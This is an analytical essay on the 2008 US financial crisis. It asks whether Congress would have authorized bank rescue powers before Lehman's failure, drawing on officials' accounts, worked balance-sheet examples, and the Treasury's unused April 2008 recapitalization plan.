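# Could the 2008 Financial Rescue Have Been Authorized Before the Crash?

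## What a rescue required in 2008 and who could authorize it

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began in the American mortgage market and became the country's worst financial panic since the 1930s. House prices had climbed for years on borrowed money, and Wall Street had packed the mortgages into securities that banks and funds around the world bought. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody could say who would bear the losses, and lenders pulled their money out of one financial firm after another. According to *Firefighting* (Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson, 2019), the United States was losing 750,000 jobs a month at the end of 2008. All three had led the government's response. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Henry Paulson was secretary of the Treasury. Timothy Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the Fed closest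 to Wall Street.

Stopping the panic took public money and legal powers that the government lacked when the panic began. Congress granted them on 3 October 2008 in the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (EESA), which created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The investment bank Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy 18 days earlier, and the House of Representatives had already voted the bill down once. Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner maintain that Congress would not have acted sooner. Judging that claim requires knowing what a rescue involves and how much of it officials could carry out on their own authority.

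### How a run brings down a firm

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that run for years, so it holds only a small part of its assets in cash. In *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, Geithner (2008) explained to the Senate Banking Committee what can happen when many depositors want their money on the same day. Even a bank whose loans are worth more than its debts may run out of cash. It then has to sell assets quickly for less than their long-run value (a "fire sale"), and the losses can ruin it.

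Deposit insurance removes most of the reason for ordinary depositors to run, but by 2008 much of American finance did not depend on deposits. An investment bank trades securities and raises money for companies, and it funds much of what it owns with very short loans, many of them in the repo market. In a repo, the firm sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan against collateral, and a firm that borrows overnight must renew or replace the loan every day. A lender who renews earns only one more night's interest and risks having its cash stuck in a bankruptcy, so a rumour can be reason enough to leave. Each departure gives the remaining lenders more reason to leave too.

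Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big independent investment banks, went through this in the second week of March 2008. According to the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*, its liquid assets had dropped by $15 billion, or 88 percent, on 13 March. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had required the firm to hold enough cash and safe securities to last a year without unsecured loans. In *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets*, SEC chairman Cox (2008) told senators that the rule had not anticipated lenders refusing to lend to Bear Stearns even against high-quality collateral worth more than the loan. No regulator's model, for commercial or investment banks, had allowed for that.

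Runs also spread because one firm's fire sale pushes down the price of securities that other firms hold. Those firms' lenders then demand more collateral, which forces more sales. According to Brookings' *Bernanke Reflects on the Recent Crisis and Fed Response*, Bernanke later identified five stages in a classic panic: losses, runs, fire sales, contagion and damage to the wider economy.

### Illiquid and insolvent: a worked example

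A firm is illiquid if it cannot raise cash in time to pay its debts, and insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth. A small balance sheet shows why the two problems need different remedies.

According to Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and that it was borrowing $50–70 billion overnight. Equity is what would remain for shareholders after the firm paid its debts, and Bear's was about 3 percent of its assets. An imaginary firm with roughly the same proportions and $100 billion of assets would have $3 billion of equity and owe $97 billion, including $15 billion borrowed overnight. In this example, its assets are $3 billion in cash and $97 billion in mortgage securities.

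| $ billion | Cash | Securities | Debts | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| **Securities lose 1** | 3 | 96 | 97 | 2 |
| Overnight lenders leave, fire sale | 0 | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| Overnight lenders leave, central bank lends 12 | 0 | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| **Securities lose 5** | 3 | 92 | 97 | −2 |
| Overnight lenders leave, central bank lends 12 | 0 | 92 | 94 | −2 |
| Government buys 6 of new shares, lenders stay | 9 | 92 | 97 | 4 |

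After the small loss, the firm is still solvent, but its overnight lenders want $15 billion back and it has only $3 billion. To raise the other $12 billion at a fire-sale discount of 25 percent, it must sell securities worth $16 billion. It loses $4 billion on the sale, twice its remaining equity, and becomes insolvent within a morning. A central bank can prevent this by acting as lender of last resort, which means lending against collateral to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere in a panic. If it lends the $12 billion, the firm sells nothing and keeps its equity. If every other lender also left, the firm would need $94 billion in total and would have $96 billion of securities to pledge.

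After the larger loss, the same loan achieves very little. It replaces one creditor with another, and the firm still owes $2 billion more than its assets are worth. The overnight lenders have been repaid in full, so the shortfall falls on the remaining creditors. If the run continues, the firm again needs $94 billion but can pledge only $92 billion, so a central bank that insists on good collateral has to stop lending before the firm has all it needs. Recapitalization does help, because it puts new equity into the firm, here with public money, so that it can absorb losses and keep operating. With $6 billion of new equity, the firm has a cushion of $4 billion, and its lenders have a reason to keep lending.

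In the same row, the government has paid $6 billion for shares in a firm whose whole equity is now $4 billion, so at least $2 billion of public money has covered losses that the lenders would otherwise have borne. The alternative is a wind-down, in which an authority takes over the firm, sells or closes it in an orderly way, and leaves the shareholders and some lenders with the losses. Ordinary bankruptcy also puts losses on them, but at a firm like Bear Stearns it would have hit thousands of trading partners suddenly and all at once. Bernanke (2008), in *Developments in the financial markets*, expected a "chaotic unwinding" of its positions, with damage well beyond finance.

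In a panic, nobody can tell for certain whether a firm is solvent. Solvency depends on what the firm's assets will eventually fetch, and Geithner (2019) observes in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* that this is hardest to estimate just when lenders are leaving and prices have dropped. Officials disagreed even about Bear Stearns. Cox told the Senate that the firm's capital had exceeded the required standards up to the day of its sale. Geithner judged the firm too weak to survive on its own with any loan the Fed could have made. Geithner's reading is more persuasive because the firms themselves computed the ratios that Cox relied on, and by September Cox (2008) conceded in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* that the standards behind those ratios had been inadequate.

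Any rescue also creates moral hazard, meaning that people who expect someone else to cover their losses take bigger risks. Lenders who got their money back from Bear Stearns had less reason to look hard at Lehman Brothers. Bernanke and colleagues accept this drawback but think that, once a crisis threatens the whole system, doing too little is far worse than doing too much. They are defending their own record, though the way losses multiply in fire sales supports their view. If a rescue power were enacted before a crisis, lenders would know in advance that help might come, which gives legislators a reason other than politics to hesitate.

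### Who held which power at the start of 2008

The Fed routinely lent to banks, and Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was well secured. It had not used that clause since the Great Depression. It could not buy a firm's shares or guarantee its debts. It could buy Treasury debt and "agency" securities, which are backed by federal agencies or government-sponsored mortgage companies. As Geithner notes, it could not buy corporate bonds or mortgage securities without such backing, whereas many other central banks could buy a much wider range of assets.

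The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had the most complete set of tools. It could take over a failing bank, finance it for a while, and sell or close it. The systemic risk exception, a clause of a 1991 law, let it go beyond its normal limits when a bank failure threatened the whole system. These powers covered only banks, which made up slightly less than half of the financial system.

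The SEC oversaw investment banks but could not lend to them or take them over. It supervised their parent companies only through a voluntary program it had set up in 2004. SEC Chairman Christopher Cox told the Senate in September 2008 that no provision of law authorized the program.

The Treasury held the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which dated from 1934 and could be used by the secretary without a new vote of Congress. But it had no general power to put money into banks. Swagel, the Treasury's former assistant secretary for economic policy, writes in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that even if the money had been available, the government had no legal way to make banks accept its capital. According to Geithner, the president could do little on his own beyond closing the stock markets and declaring a bank holiday.

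Everything else needed congressional approval. Congress could act quickly on a measure it supported, as it did with the economic stimulus package that President George W. Bush signed on 13 February 2008, about two weeks after its introduction. But public money for banks was much harder to ask for.

The rescue of Bear Stearns shows how far the Fed's lending could stretch. On Friday 14 March 2008 the Fed lent the firm $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, the New York Fed made the purchase possible by lending about $29 billion to a new company that took about $30 billion of Bear Stearns' assets, with JPMorgan bearing roughly the first $1 billion of any losses.

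JPMorgan supplied the new equity in that rescue. The New York Fed had first asked the Treasury to guarantee the Fed against losses, but Paulson, after consulting the department's general counsel, said he had no authority to do so and wrote a letter of support instead. The Fed's loan could not have saved the firm without a willing buyer, and each further failure would leave fewer buyers strong enough to take over the next firm.

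Geithner writes that nobody in the government had authority to inject capital into any financial firm, or to do for a large investment bank or insurer what the FDIC did for a failing bank. The first claim is a little too sweeping, because the FDIC used the systemic risk exception in late September 2008 to support Wachovia, a large bank, while it was still open. But that support went to one bank that was about to fail, and no law authorized a program to recapitalize the banking system.

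The gap was publicly known more than five months before Lehman failed. On 3 April 2008, Geithner told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed had no authority to take an equity interest in Bear Stearns. At the same hearing, Cox pointed out that Congress had written rules for resolving troubled commercial banks but none for investment banks. He thought the same principle should cover other firms whose failure could endanger the system, but he did not ask for a specific power. He left it to regulators and Congress to consider what further steps, if any, they needed to take.

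### Timeline, August 2007 to 14 October 2008

Most of these dates come from the New York Fed chronology. The information on the Treasury's internal work in March and the meeting of 18 September comes from Swagel, and the information on the Senate vote comes from the magazine Benefits Canada.

- **9 August 2007:** The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds because it cannot value their mortgage assets.
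- **13 September 2007:** The Bank of England makes an emergency loan to Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank.
- **12 December 2007:** The Fed announces auctions of loans to banks.
- **13 February 2008:** The Economic Stimulus Act becomes law.
- **17 February 2008:** Britain nationalizes Northern Rock.
- **March 2008:** Treasury staff first write down the options that later become TARP.
- **14 March 2008:** The Fed lends to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan.
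- **16 March 2008:** JPMorgan agrees to buy Bear Stearns; the Fed opens a lending facility for the other investment banks.
- **11 July 2008:** The FDIC takes over IndyMac, a failed mortgage lender.
- **13 July 2008:** The Fed authorizes loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned mortgage companies chartered by Congress.
- **15 July 2008:** Paulson asks Congress for money to support the two companies.
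- **Later in July 2008:** Congress grants the request in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA).
- **7 September 2008:** The government puts Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, taking control while they go on operating.
- **15 September 2008:** Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy.
- **16 September 2008:** The Fed lends $85 billion to the insurer AIG; a large money market fund falls below $1 a share.
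- **18 September 2008:** Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for $700 billion.
- **19 September 2008:** The Treasury guarantees money market funds.
- **25 September 2008:** Regulators close Washington Mutual, a large savings bank.
- **29 September 2008:** The House rejects the rescue bill.
- **1 October 2008:** The Senate passes a revised bill.
- **3 October 2008:** The House passes it, and President Bush signs EESA into law.
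- **14 October 2008:** The Treasury announces $250 billion of capital for banks, and nine large banks agree to take part.

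## The claim that Congress would act only after a crash

The officials' claim that Congress would not have acted sooner comes in several versions, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Swagel's version of the claim appears in his paper from the spring of 2009. Treasury staff had started listing rescue options in March 2008 but saw little prospect that Congress would approve any of them. On page 4 he writes that legislation would be possible only when Paulson and Bernanke could attest that the crisis was "at the doorstep", and that by then it might be too late. On page 33 he calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have given the Treasury secretary a $500 billion fund in the spring of 2008, when the economy was still growing and the tax rebates from the February stimulus were only starting to go out. He found it "doubly unimaginable" that Congress would create such a fund and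 let it sit unused.

Kiplinger's *Bernanke's Ultimate Legacy* quotes Bernanke as writing that Congress "would never have acted" without "the failure of some large firm" and the damage that came with it. Geithner said at *Ten Years On*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held ten years after the crisis, that the political will usually appears only when things are "way past the point of no return". Paulson told Marketplace, an American radio program, that he did not think he, Bernanke or Geithner had believed they had a chance of getting the powers earlier. In *Firefighting*, Bernanke and colleagues use this history to argue for standing authority, meaning emergency powers that are already in law before a crisis begins. They warn on page 7 that their successors will otherwise have to "lobby politicians to upgrade the fire department while the fire is already burning".

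Swagel's wording and Bernanke's differ in meaning, because a crisis can be imminent before any large firm has failed. In July 2008 Congress passed HERA while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in private hands and two months before Lehman's bankruptcy. That fits Swagel's version but is hard to reconcile with Bernanke's, if he meant it as a general rule. The House then voted down the bank rescue two weeks after Lehman failed, so even a spectacular failure did not guarantee a majority. At most, the officials can defend the claim that visible danger was necessary for Congress to act, and even that depends on four separate assumptions, about votes, market reactions, proof and scale.

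### Whether the votes were there

In Swagel's account, the votes were missing mostly because Democrats, who had controlled both chambers since the start of 2007, would not have backed such an unpopular rescue without the political cover of a fair number of Republican votes. House Republicans, he argues, would have balked at letting the government buy a large part of the banking system. Relations between the Democratic leadership and the Bush White House were also poor.

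A head count from the spring of 2008 showing a majority, or a committee chairman's offer to sponsor a bill, would be evidence against the claim that Congress would act only after a crash. Neither has surfaced, but the officials' direct evidence for the claim is thin too. Paulson told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that they had "actually consulted with Barney Frank and with others". Frank, a Democrat, chaired the House Financial Services Committee, so his answer would matter a great deal, but Paulson did not say what it was. Geithner writes that Congress "was not prepared to act on additional authority" over the summer. His only support, in a footnote, is a remark Frank made about resistance within the party caucuses while he and Paulson were discussing early drafts of the TARP bill, so it is evidence of what members thought in September, when they faced a vote.

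Bernanke's recollection of the day after Lehman failed is better evidence. President Bush had sent him and Paulson to explain the AIG loan to congressional leaders. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, thanked them but made clear that the meeting did not amount to congressional approval. The Fed did not need that approval, so Reid was refusing even to share the blame for the loan. If leaders kept that much distance after Lehman had failed, they seem unlikely to have sponsored a fund for banks in May.

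Swagel is equally sure that Congress "would never have approved" a proposal to put capital into banks. Congress never voted on such a proposal, because the Treasury asked for money to buy troubled assets instead. Within two weeks of the bill's passage, the Treasury was buying bank shares under the same law.

### Whether a refusal would have started the panic

Paulson himself emphasizes the danger of asking Congress and being refused. He told Marketplace that "the worst thing we could do" was to tell Congress that the whole system would collapse without new powers, "and then not get them". Such a request could have set off a run like the one on Bear Stearns by showing overnight lenders that the Treasury expected large failures and could not handle them. A refusal would also have shown them that no help was coming.

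A public request to Congress that markets took calmly, or better a public refusal, would be evidence against the claim that asking early would have set off a panic. The House vote of 29 September points the other way, since Bernanke and colleagues describe that rejection as "market-crushing", though the panic was already two weeks old. But Paulson also gave evidence against his own argument. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Warren Buffett had publicly said he felt confident enough to invest in Goldman Sachs that September because the Treasury was asking Congress for TARP, which Congress had not yet approved.

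Paulson was also describing one kind of request, in which officials "scream" about a national emergency. Governments often ask for powers more quietly. On 31 March 2008, two weeks after the Bear Stearns rescue, the Treasury published a long-planned blueprint for reorganizing financial regulation. Swagel reports that the press mistook it for the Treasury's response to the crisis, and he mentions no market alarm. Officials could probably have raised a missing legal power as quietly, but they could not have persuaded reluctant members to vote for hundreds of billions of dollars without describing the danger. The more vividly they described it, the more harm a refusal would have done. This problem is the most convincing part of the officials' case, and it applies much more to money than to legal powers.

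### Whether anyone could prove the danger

*Firefighting* says that early in a crisis it is hard to tell a brush fire from "a five-alarm conflagration". René Stulz, an economist who published a comment on Swagel's paper, is a severe critic of the Treasury, yet some arithmetic in his comment supports this point. In mid-2007 investors held about $1.3 trillion of securities backed by subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Banks held at least another $300 billion of such loans directly. If half of these borrowers defaulted and lenders lost half of each bad loan, the total loss would be a quarter of $1.6 trillion, or $400 billion. Stulz notes that this is less than half of what investors lost in the 1987 stock market crash, which did not lead to a massive recession. He also notes that in 2007 the rating agency Moody's expected far smaller losses.

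A $500 billion request to Congress that summer would have exceeded the entire worst-case loss, of which banks would bear only a part. But this comparison does not account for how quickly the losses reached bank capital. Banks had to value mortgage securities at market prices, so their capital fell as soon as default became more likely or nervous buyers demanded a higher return. The same losses on ordinary loans would have appeared slowly, as borrowers stopped paying.

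The excuse is weaker if officials understood this well before September, and by the spring of 2008 they understood much of it. Treasury planners were using an estimate of $250 billion in mortgage losses at American financial institutions. Stulz argues that the fall of Bear Stearns made it "transparently clear" that investment banks could suffer runs. Stulz also says that supervisors from the main financial centers had already reported growing worry about the firms that guaranteed other firms' debts. After March, officials could have explained to Congress how a collapse would happen, though not when.

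They had also made their own case harder to prove. Geithner acknowledges that the Fed's lending to keep the system liquid "might mask the severity of the problem" and so delay politicians' recognition that more was necessary. Some people inside the Fed objected to the lending on these grounds at the time. Geithner and Bernanke thought the lending was worth this risk, and they were surely right, since the alternative was to let firms fail as a demonstration. But Congress failed to see the danger in the summer of 2008 partly because of that lending.

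### Whether a smaller power would have worked

Geithner's account suggests that modest powers would not have been enough, even if Congress had been willing to grant them in the spring. In the Marketplace interview, he says that stopping a panic takes force that is "dramatically large relative to the problem", because lenders stay only if they believe that everyone else will be safe too. His 2019 essay cites Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on central banking, who thought the worst policy was to lend a great deal without convincing the public that the lending would be enough.

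A limited fund that stopped a run or gained useful time would be evidence against Geithner's view, but the months after October 2008 mostly support it. The first $250 billion of capital, together with an FDIC guarantee of new bank debt, produced the first real break in the panic. That effect wore off over the next three months, and by January many people believed the system needed another trillion dollars. Swagel reports internal New York Fed estimates that banks would need perhaps $100 billion more in a moderate recession and perhaps another $250 billion or more in a severe one. If the effect of $250 billion and a debt guarantee wore off that quickly, a token fund in May would have done little.

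The crash did not produce complete powers either, since legislators who act in a panic grant what officials request at the time, and sometimes less. In a passage from his memoir *Stress Test*, excerpted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *From Tim Geithner* (2014), Geithner recalls the debate in early 2009 over what to do if the government had to take a majority stake in a bank. He writes that the government's authority still "didn't really allow preemptive nationalization".

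The need for overwhelming force is a reason to want a large fund, but it does not explain why there was no legal procedure for taking over a failing investment bank. Congress could have enacted one without spending any money at the time.

### Other explanations for the silence

No bill to recapitalize banks came before Congress until September 2008, so nobody knows how members would have voted earlier. At the Brookings discussion of Swagel's paper, Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, said Treasury officials sometimes want a power but don't request it because they are convinced that Congress will refuse. He contrasted this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where officials did go to Congress. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who published a comment on the paper, argued that political constraints change under pressure and that Paulson himself had changed his mind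 about buying bank shares because economists pressed him to. Another participant, Justin Wolfers, thought it was a big mistake to take public positions without knowing how politics works.

Zingales also doubted that the law constrained the Treasury as tightly as Swagel claims. He suggested that the Fed could have ordered a very large bank recapitalization, with the Treasury supplying whatever capital private investors would not. But in the spring of 2008 the Treasury had no money to supply and would have had to ask Congress for it. His criticism of the Treasury's preparation is stronger. Six months passed between Bear Stearns and Lehman, and by his reading of Swagel's account the visible result was three pages of draft legislation. David Romer, an economist at the same meeting, asked why a plan that had been in preparation since March was so minimal in September.

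Officials may also have held off asking because they did not expect to need the power. Swagel writes that for several months in the second quarter of 2008 "things seemed to be improving". He and his colleagues thought the Fed's lending to investment banks, which began in March, had removed the risk of another sudden collapse for lack of cash. They expected housing to stop dragging on growth by the end of the year and the economy to rebound in 2009. Officials' public statements at the time were consistent with this account. In early April, according to The Washington Times (2008), Bernanke advised Congress to let the stimulus work and wait until the next year to consider more economic measures. On 9 July The Washington Times (2008) reported his hope that the crisis would have subsided by 2009. Two weeks later Geithner (2008), in *Systemic Risk and Financial Markets*, told the House Financial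 Services Committee that the system was going through "a very challenging period of adjustment".

Calm public statements prove little by themselves, because officials in a fragile market have every reason to sound calm. Paulson has since said that they "erred on the side of stability" so as not to spook investors. Swagel's evidence is stronger because he describes what the Treasury privately expected and gains nothing by admitting that it was wrong. Bernanke told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he wished he had seen the situation better well before the crisis. He doubted that this would have prevented the crisis, given how slowly government works, but thought they could at least have explained it better and "gotten ahead on some things a little bit".

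The officials who make this claim have an interest in it. If Congress would certainly have refused, nobody can blame them for failing to ask, and the responsibility falls on legislators who never received a request. All three men have written memoirs defending this account. Swagel concedes that readers will see his paper as defensive, if not self-serving. Zingales replies that any decision looks like the best one available if the person who made it gets to describe the constraints. He points out that within weeks the Treasury went from rejecting capital injections to making them, and he sarcastically summarizes the official explanation as "The constraints had changed!"

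He also thinks the administration had earned some of the resistance. It had lost Congress's trust over Iraq's alleged weapons, and he thinks it lost more because the Fed kept taking on risk through loans that few people in Washington understood. If he is right, Congress might have refused this Treasury in May 2008 but listened to another. Stulz says he has no expertise on the political question. He criticizes what officials did in the year before Lehman, when he thinks they had "ample time" to prepare for the worst case. That criticism would hold even if the officials are right about Congress, because they could have prepared a plan without a vote.

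### Do financial laws always follow crises?

The officials would have a stronger case if Congress had always waited for a crash before acting. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that it has. Under what she calls the "iron law of financial regulation", major financial statutes are "invariably crisis driven". She says Congress passes them in a hurry, when little is known about what went wrong, and advocates use the opening to sell proposals they had already prepared. Her theory grew out of her attack on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of accounting scandals and is her main example. Scholars who favor financial regulation much more than she does often accept her account of the timing. They worry that Congress loses interest once the crisis has passed, and that the industry then weakens the new rules.

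Legal scholars who traced seven landmark statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, reject the "iron law" that Congress acts only after a crash. They found that financial crises prompted some major laws, but so did close elections and the merger of very large banks. Proposals usually changed a great deal on the way through Congress, and the coalitions behind them were temporary, sometimes breaking up before the debate had ended. The scholars conclude that predicting which events will move Congress is close to impossible. If they are right, Paulson could not have known that Congress would say no in May 2008, though he was certain of it.

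This evidence does not show that Congress would have said yes before the crash. A pandemic is a disaster too, though not a financial one. Voting for a law that lets banks merge or reorganizes their regulators is also much easier than voting for one that gives public money to unpopular firms. Both sides of this dispute study laws that passed. Judging the officials' claim would also require a list of the powers that Congress refused and those that nobody dared to request, which is much harder to compile.

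The record supports the officials' claim on public money for banks in particular. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, noted during the debate over the rescue that governments had typically waited until bank failures were widespread. The first wave of failures among American savings and loans, which were specialized mortgage lenders, came in the early 1980s, but Congress did not create an agency to dispose of their assets until 1989. EESA came faster and was signed about 14 months after the first freeze in August 2007. The magazine treated the request as pre-emptive because most of the banks it would help had not failed. It also noted that acting early was difficult because the benefits were hypothetical to members of Congress.

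Japan took far longer to act, although Geithner argues that parliamentary governments can usually pass emergency powers more readily than an American president can. Japanese banks began to fail in 1991. In 1996 the government used public money to cover losses at the *jusen*, a group of bankrupt housing lenders, and voters were so angry that ministers ruled out public money for banks in general. They reversed themselves only after a large bank and one of the country's biggest brokerages collapsed in November 1997. Parliament approved capital for the banks early in 1998, and the same year it set up a way to take over large insolvent ones. According to Zingales, the government declared victory after the first recapitalization and then had to carry out four more. Japan's experience supports the officials on two points, since an unpopular early rescue made the next one harder and the first round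 of capital was too small. It doesn't settle whether Congress would have approved a rescue before the crash, because Japanese ministers ruled out the option in 1996, before parliament had a general bank rescue to vote on.

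## Treasury's unused plan of April 2008 to recapitalize banks

Unlike Japan's ministers in 1996, American officials wrote a plan. Five months before Lehman failed, two Treasury officials finished a ten-page plan to support the banks with $500 billion of public money. Paulson and Bernanke found it reasonable but set it aside until September.

### How the plan came about

Paulson first wanted private investors to supply the capital. In late 2007 he pressed financial firms to sell new shares, and many did. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), by three people who worked on the bank rescue at Paulson's Treasury, puts the total at more than $83 billion for the second half of the year. Citigroup took $7.5 billion from the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and Morgan Stanley took $5.6 billion from the China Investment Corporation. But the investors demanded favorable terms, and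 the deals often unsettled markets. When Paulson privately asked the heads of other large firms to raise capital too, most refused because they did not want to dilute their shareholders or look weak.

He also tried to organize a private fund. Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were to pool $75 billion or more and buy assets from "structured investment vehicles", companies that banks kept off their balance sheets and financed with short-term loans. The banks could not agree on prices, and the fund never opened. Swagel notes that it would have helped little anyway, because holding assets until markets calm down does not help a bank that is short of equity.

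Treasury officials grew more worried in January 2008, when Paulson and his aide Neel Kashkari spoke by phone with Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor at the Fed. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari recalled Greenspan saying quietly that this might be a "one in 100 year event". In February Paulson asked his staff to explore options with Fed staff. They wrote a first list in March, the month of the Bear Stearns rescue, and Kashkari and Swagel developed it into a memo dated 15 April. They called it the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan, after the fire alarm behind a glass pane. *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023) reports that the two men went with Paulson to Bernanke's office at the Fed to present it.

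### The four options

Kashkari remembers "six or eight different ideas" in the memo. Swagel and Jester et al. each list four, and their lists are nearly identical: buying troubled assets, insuring them, buying shares in banks, and refinancing mortgages on a large scale.

Paulson liked asset purchases best. The government would have bought $500 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks could not easily sell. Private asset managers would have run the portfolio, while taxpayers carried the risk and collected any returns. Jester and colleagues describe the hoped-for benefit as more lending once these assets were off banks' balance sheets. Kashkari and Swagel doubted this from the start. Andrew Ross Sorkin, a New York Times journalist, obtained their memo for his book *Too Big to Fail*. His article *Treasury's Secret "Break The Glass" Plan* (2013) quotes two of the drawbacks they listed. There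 was "No guarantee banks will resume lending," and asset purchases alone would do nothing for homeowners, although the two officials expected "enormous political pressure" to help them.

The bigger difficulty is that buying assets recapitalizes a bank only if the government overpays. After the larger loss, the imaginary firm from the worked example has $92 billion of securities and equity of minus $2 billion. The table compares how different uses of public money would affect it, in billions of dollars.

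| What the Treasury does | Money paid out now | Firm's equity afterwards | Public loss if the securities stay at 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all the securities for 92 | 92 | −2 | 0 |
| Buys all the securities for 97 | 97 | 3 | 5 |
| Insures the securities at 97, free of charge | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Buys 5 of new shares | 5 | 3 | At least 2 |

An insolvent firm that sells securities at the market price gets cash of equal value and stays insolvent. If the Treasury had spent $500 billion on banks' securities under its April 2008 plan, paying 10 percent more than the banks' own valuations, it would have added only about $45 billion to their equity.

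By September at the latest, Paulson had an answer to this. He thought that the announcement of a very large buyer would by itself push up the price of mortgage securities everywhere, so that banks could revalue everything they still held. He may have been right that prices would rise. But auctions could also have produced prices below the banks' own valuations and exposed losses that investors had not yet counted, which worried Jester and colleagues when they designed the program.

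Insuring mortgage assets has the same result. The government promises to cover losses on mortgages or mortgage securities, so their owner can count on a minimum value, and the Treasury pays nothing until losses occur. Swagel points out that charging too little for this insurance amounts to paying too much for the assets, but is politically easier because the subsidy is harder to see. He drew that lesson in 2009, after the Treasury and the Fed had insured some of the assets of Citigroup and Bank of America.

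Buying shares gives a bank the most capital per dollar because the whole sum counts as equity. Jester and colleagues estimate that each dollar invested in a bank supports $8 to $12 of lending. Paulson objected mostly on principle. He opposed anything that people could describe as nationalization because he expected government owners to interfere, and he feared that the banks would struggle to become profitable and return to private hands. These were serious concerns, but in the example above buying shares is the cheapest way for taxpayers to make the firm solvent again.

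Large-scale refinancing would have let struggling homeowners replace expensive mortgages with cheaper ones insured against default by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. The investors who held the old loans would have received cash. Fewer defaults would then have supported the value of mortgage securities "from the bottom up", as Swagel puts it. This would also have addressed the complaint that the rescue ignored homeowners.

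Swagel gives three reasons for doubting that refinancing mortgages through the FHA could work. Congress was reluctant to help people who had bought homes they could never afford. The FHA was near the limit of its capacity, partly because Congress had not funded new computer systems for it. And many borrowers were, as he puts it, "in the wrong house, not the wrong mortgage", so a lower interest rate would not have saved them. The Treasury's more modest FHA proposals of 2007 would have reached perhaps 500,000 families, while about 1.8 million subprime loans faced a change of interest rate between 2008 and 2010.

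### Why the plan never went to Congress

In the passages Sorkin quotes, the memo's writers expected a public fight over homeowners but gave no reason for keeping the plan from Congress. The reasons come from what participants said afterwards, and they differ depending on who gave them and when.

Kashkari told Marketplace in 2018 that Paulson and Bernanke both thought the plan seemed reasonable, but that "there's no way we can go to Congress right now". He recalled the expected response as "They'll say you're crazy." Jester and colleagues, writing the same year, repeat Swagel's word "unimaginable" and Paulson's fear of a refusal. They cite Paulson's memoir for the memo, so their account is not fully independent of his.

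Kashkari had given a different account in a May 2009 lecture published by Knowledge at Wharton. He said that Paulson and Bernanke had foreseen a time when private investors might stop supplying capital, leaving only the federal government to do it. Public money "was not our first choice". By this account, the plan was meant for an event that had not yet happened, and nobody would have sent it to Congress in April, whether or not Congress was receptive.

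Both explanations can be true, but they affect the officials' defence differently. If officials were waiting for private capital to dry up before using the plan, Congress was not what held it back in April. The officials also disliked the plan itself. Jester and colleagues call government investment in banks "anathema" to their policy views, and Kashkari says the administration "hated the idea of intervening". An expected refusal from Congress would probably have been enough to stop the plan, and it seems equally likely that the people in charge were relieved not to have to try. No participant describes a time when Paulson wanted to go ahead and a congressional leader refused.

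### What an earlier request could have looked like

Officials had enough figures in the spring of 2008 to estimate roughly how much capital banks lacked. Subtracting the $83 billion or so that firms had raised in late 2007 from the Treasury's planning figure of $250 billion in mortgage losses leaves a shortfall of about $170 billion. The shortfall was probably larger, since financial firms sell shares every year and the 2007 total was only a little more than 20 percent above the total for the same months of 2006. If 2006 was a normal year, only about $14 billion of the money was extra, and the shortfall was around $235 billion. Neither estimate accounts for bank profits, which would reduce the shortfall.

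Judging by later figures, this estimate seems to have been about right or somewhat low. The consulting firm Brattle (2008) calculated that American banks wrote down about $400 billion between mid-2007 and mid-2008 and raised only $200 billion of new equity. The shortfall equalled about a sixth of the $1.17 trillion of equity they had left. Because write-downs follow market prices, the banks might have recovered some of the $400 billion, but overnight lenders had little reason to wait.

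A request for perhaps $100 billion to match private investments dollar for dollar would have fitted these figures. The first draft of the Treasury's capital program in October included such matching, but officials dropped it because by then even the strongest banks could not sell shares to the public, which they could still do in April. With a matching fund, the Treasury would have asked Congress for a fifth of the sum in the memo, and private investors would have had to risk their own money first, which might have made the plan easier for Republicans to accept.

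The plan faced several obstacles. The bank chiefs who had refused to raise capital in 2007 would still have worried about looking weak, and the government could not make them take part. Weak banks might have been the only ones to sign up, which would have marked them out for a run. Congress also had reason to distrust the Treasury's numbers. In May 2007 Treasury economists had forecast that foreclosures would peak in 2008 and then subside. FDIC staff pointed out that their model left out how carelessly lenders had granted subprime mortgages since 2005. Kashkari admits that the Treasury "kept underestimating" the crisis.

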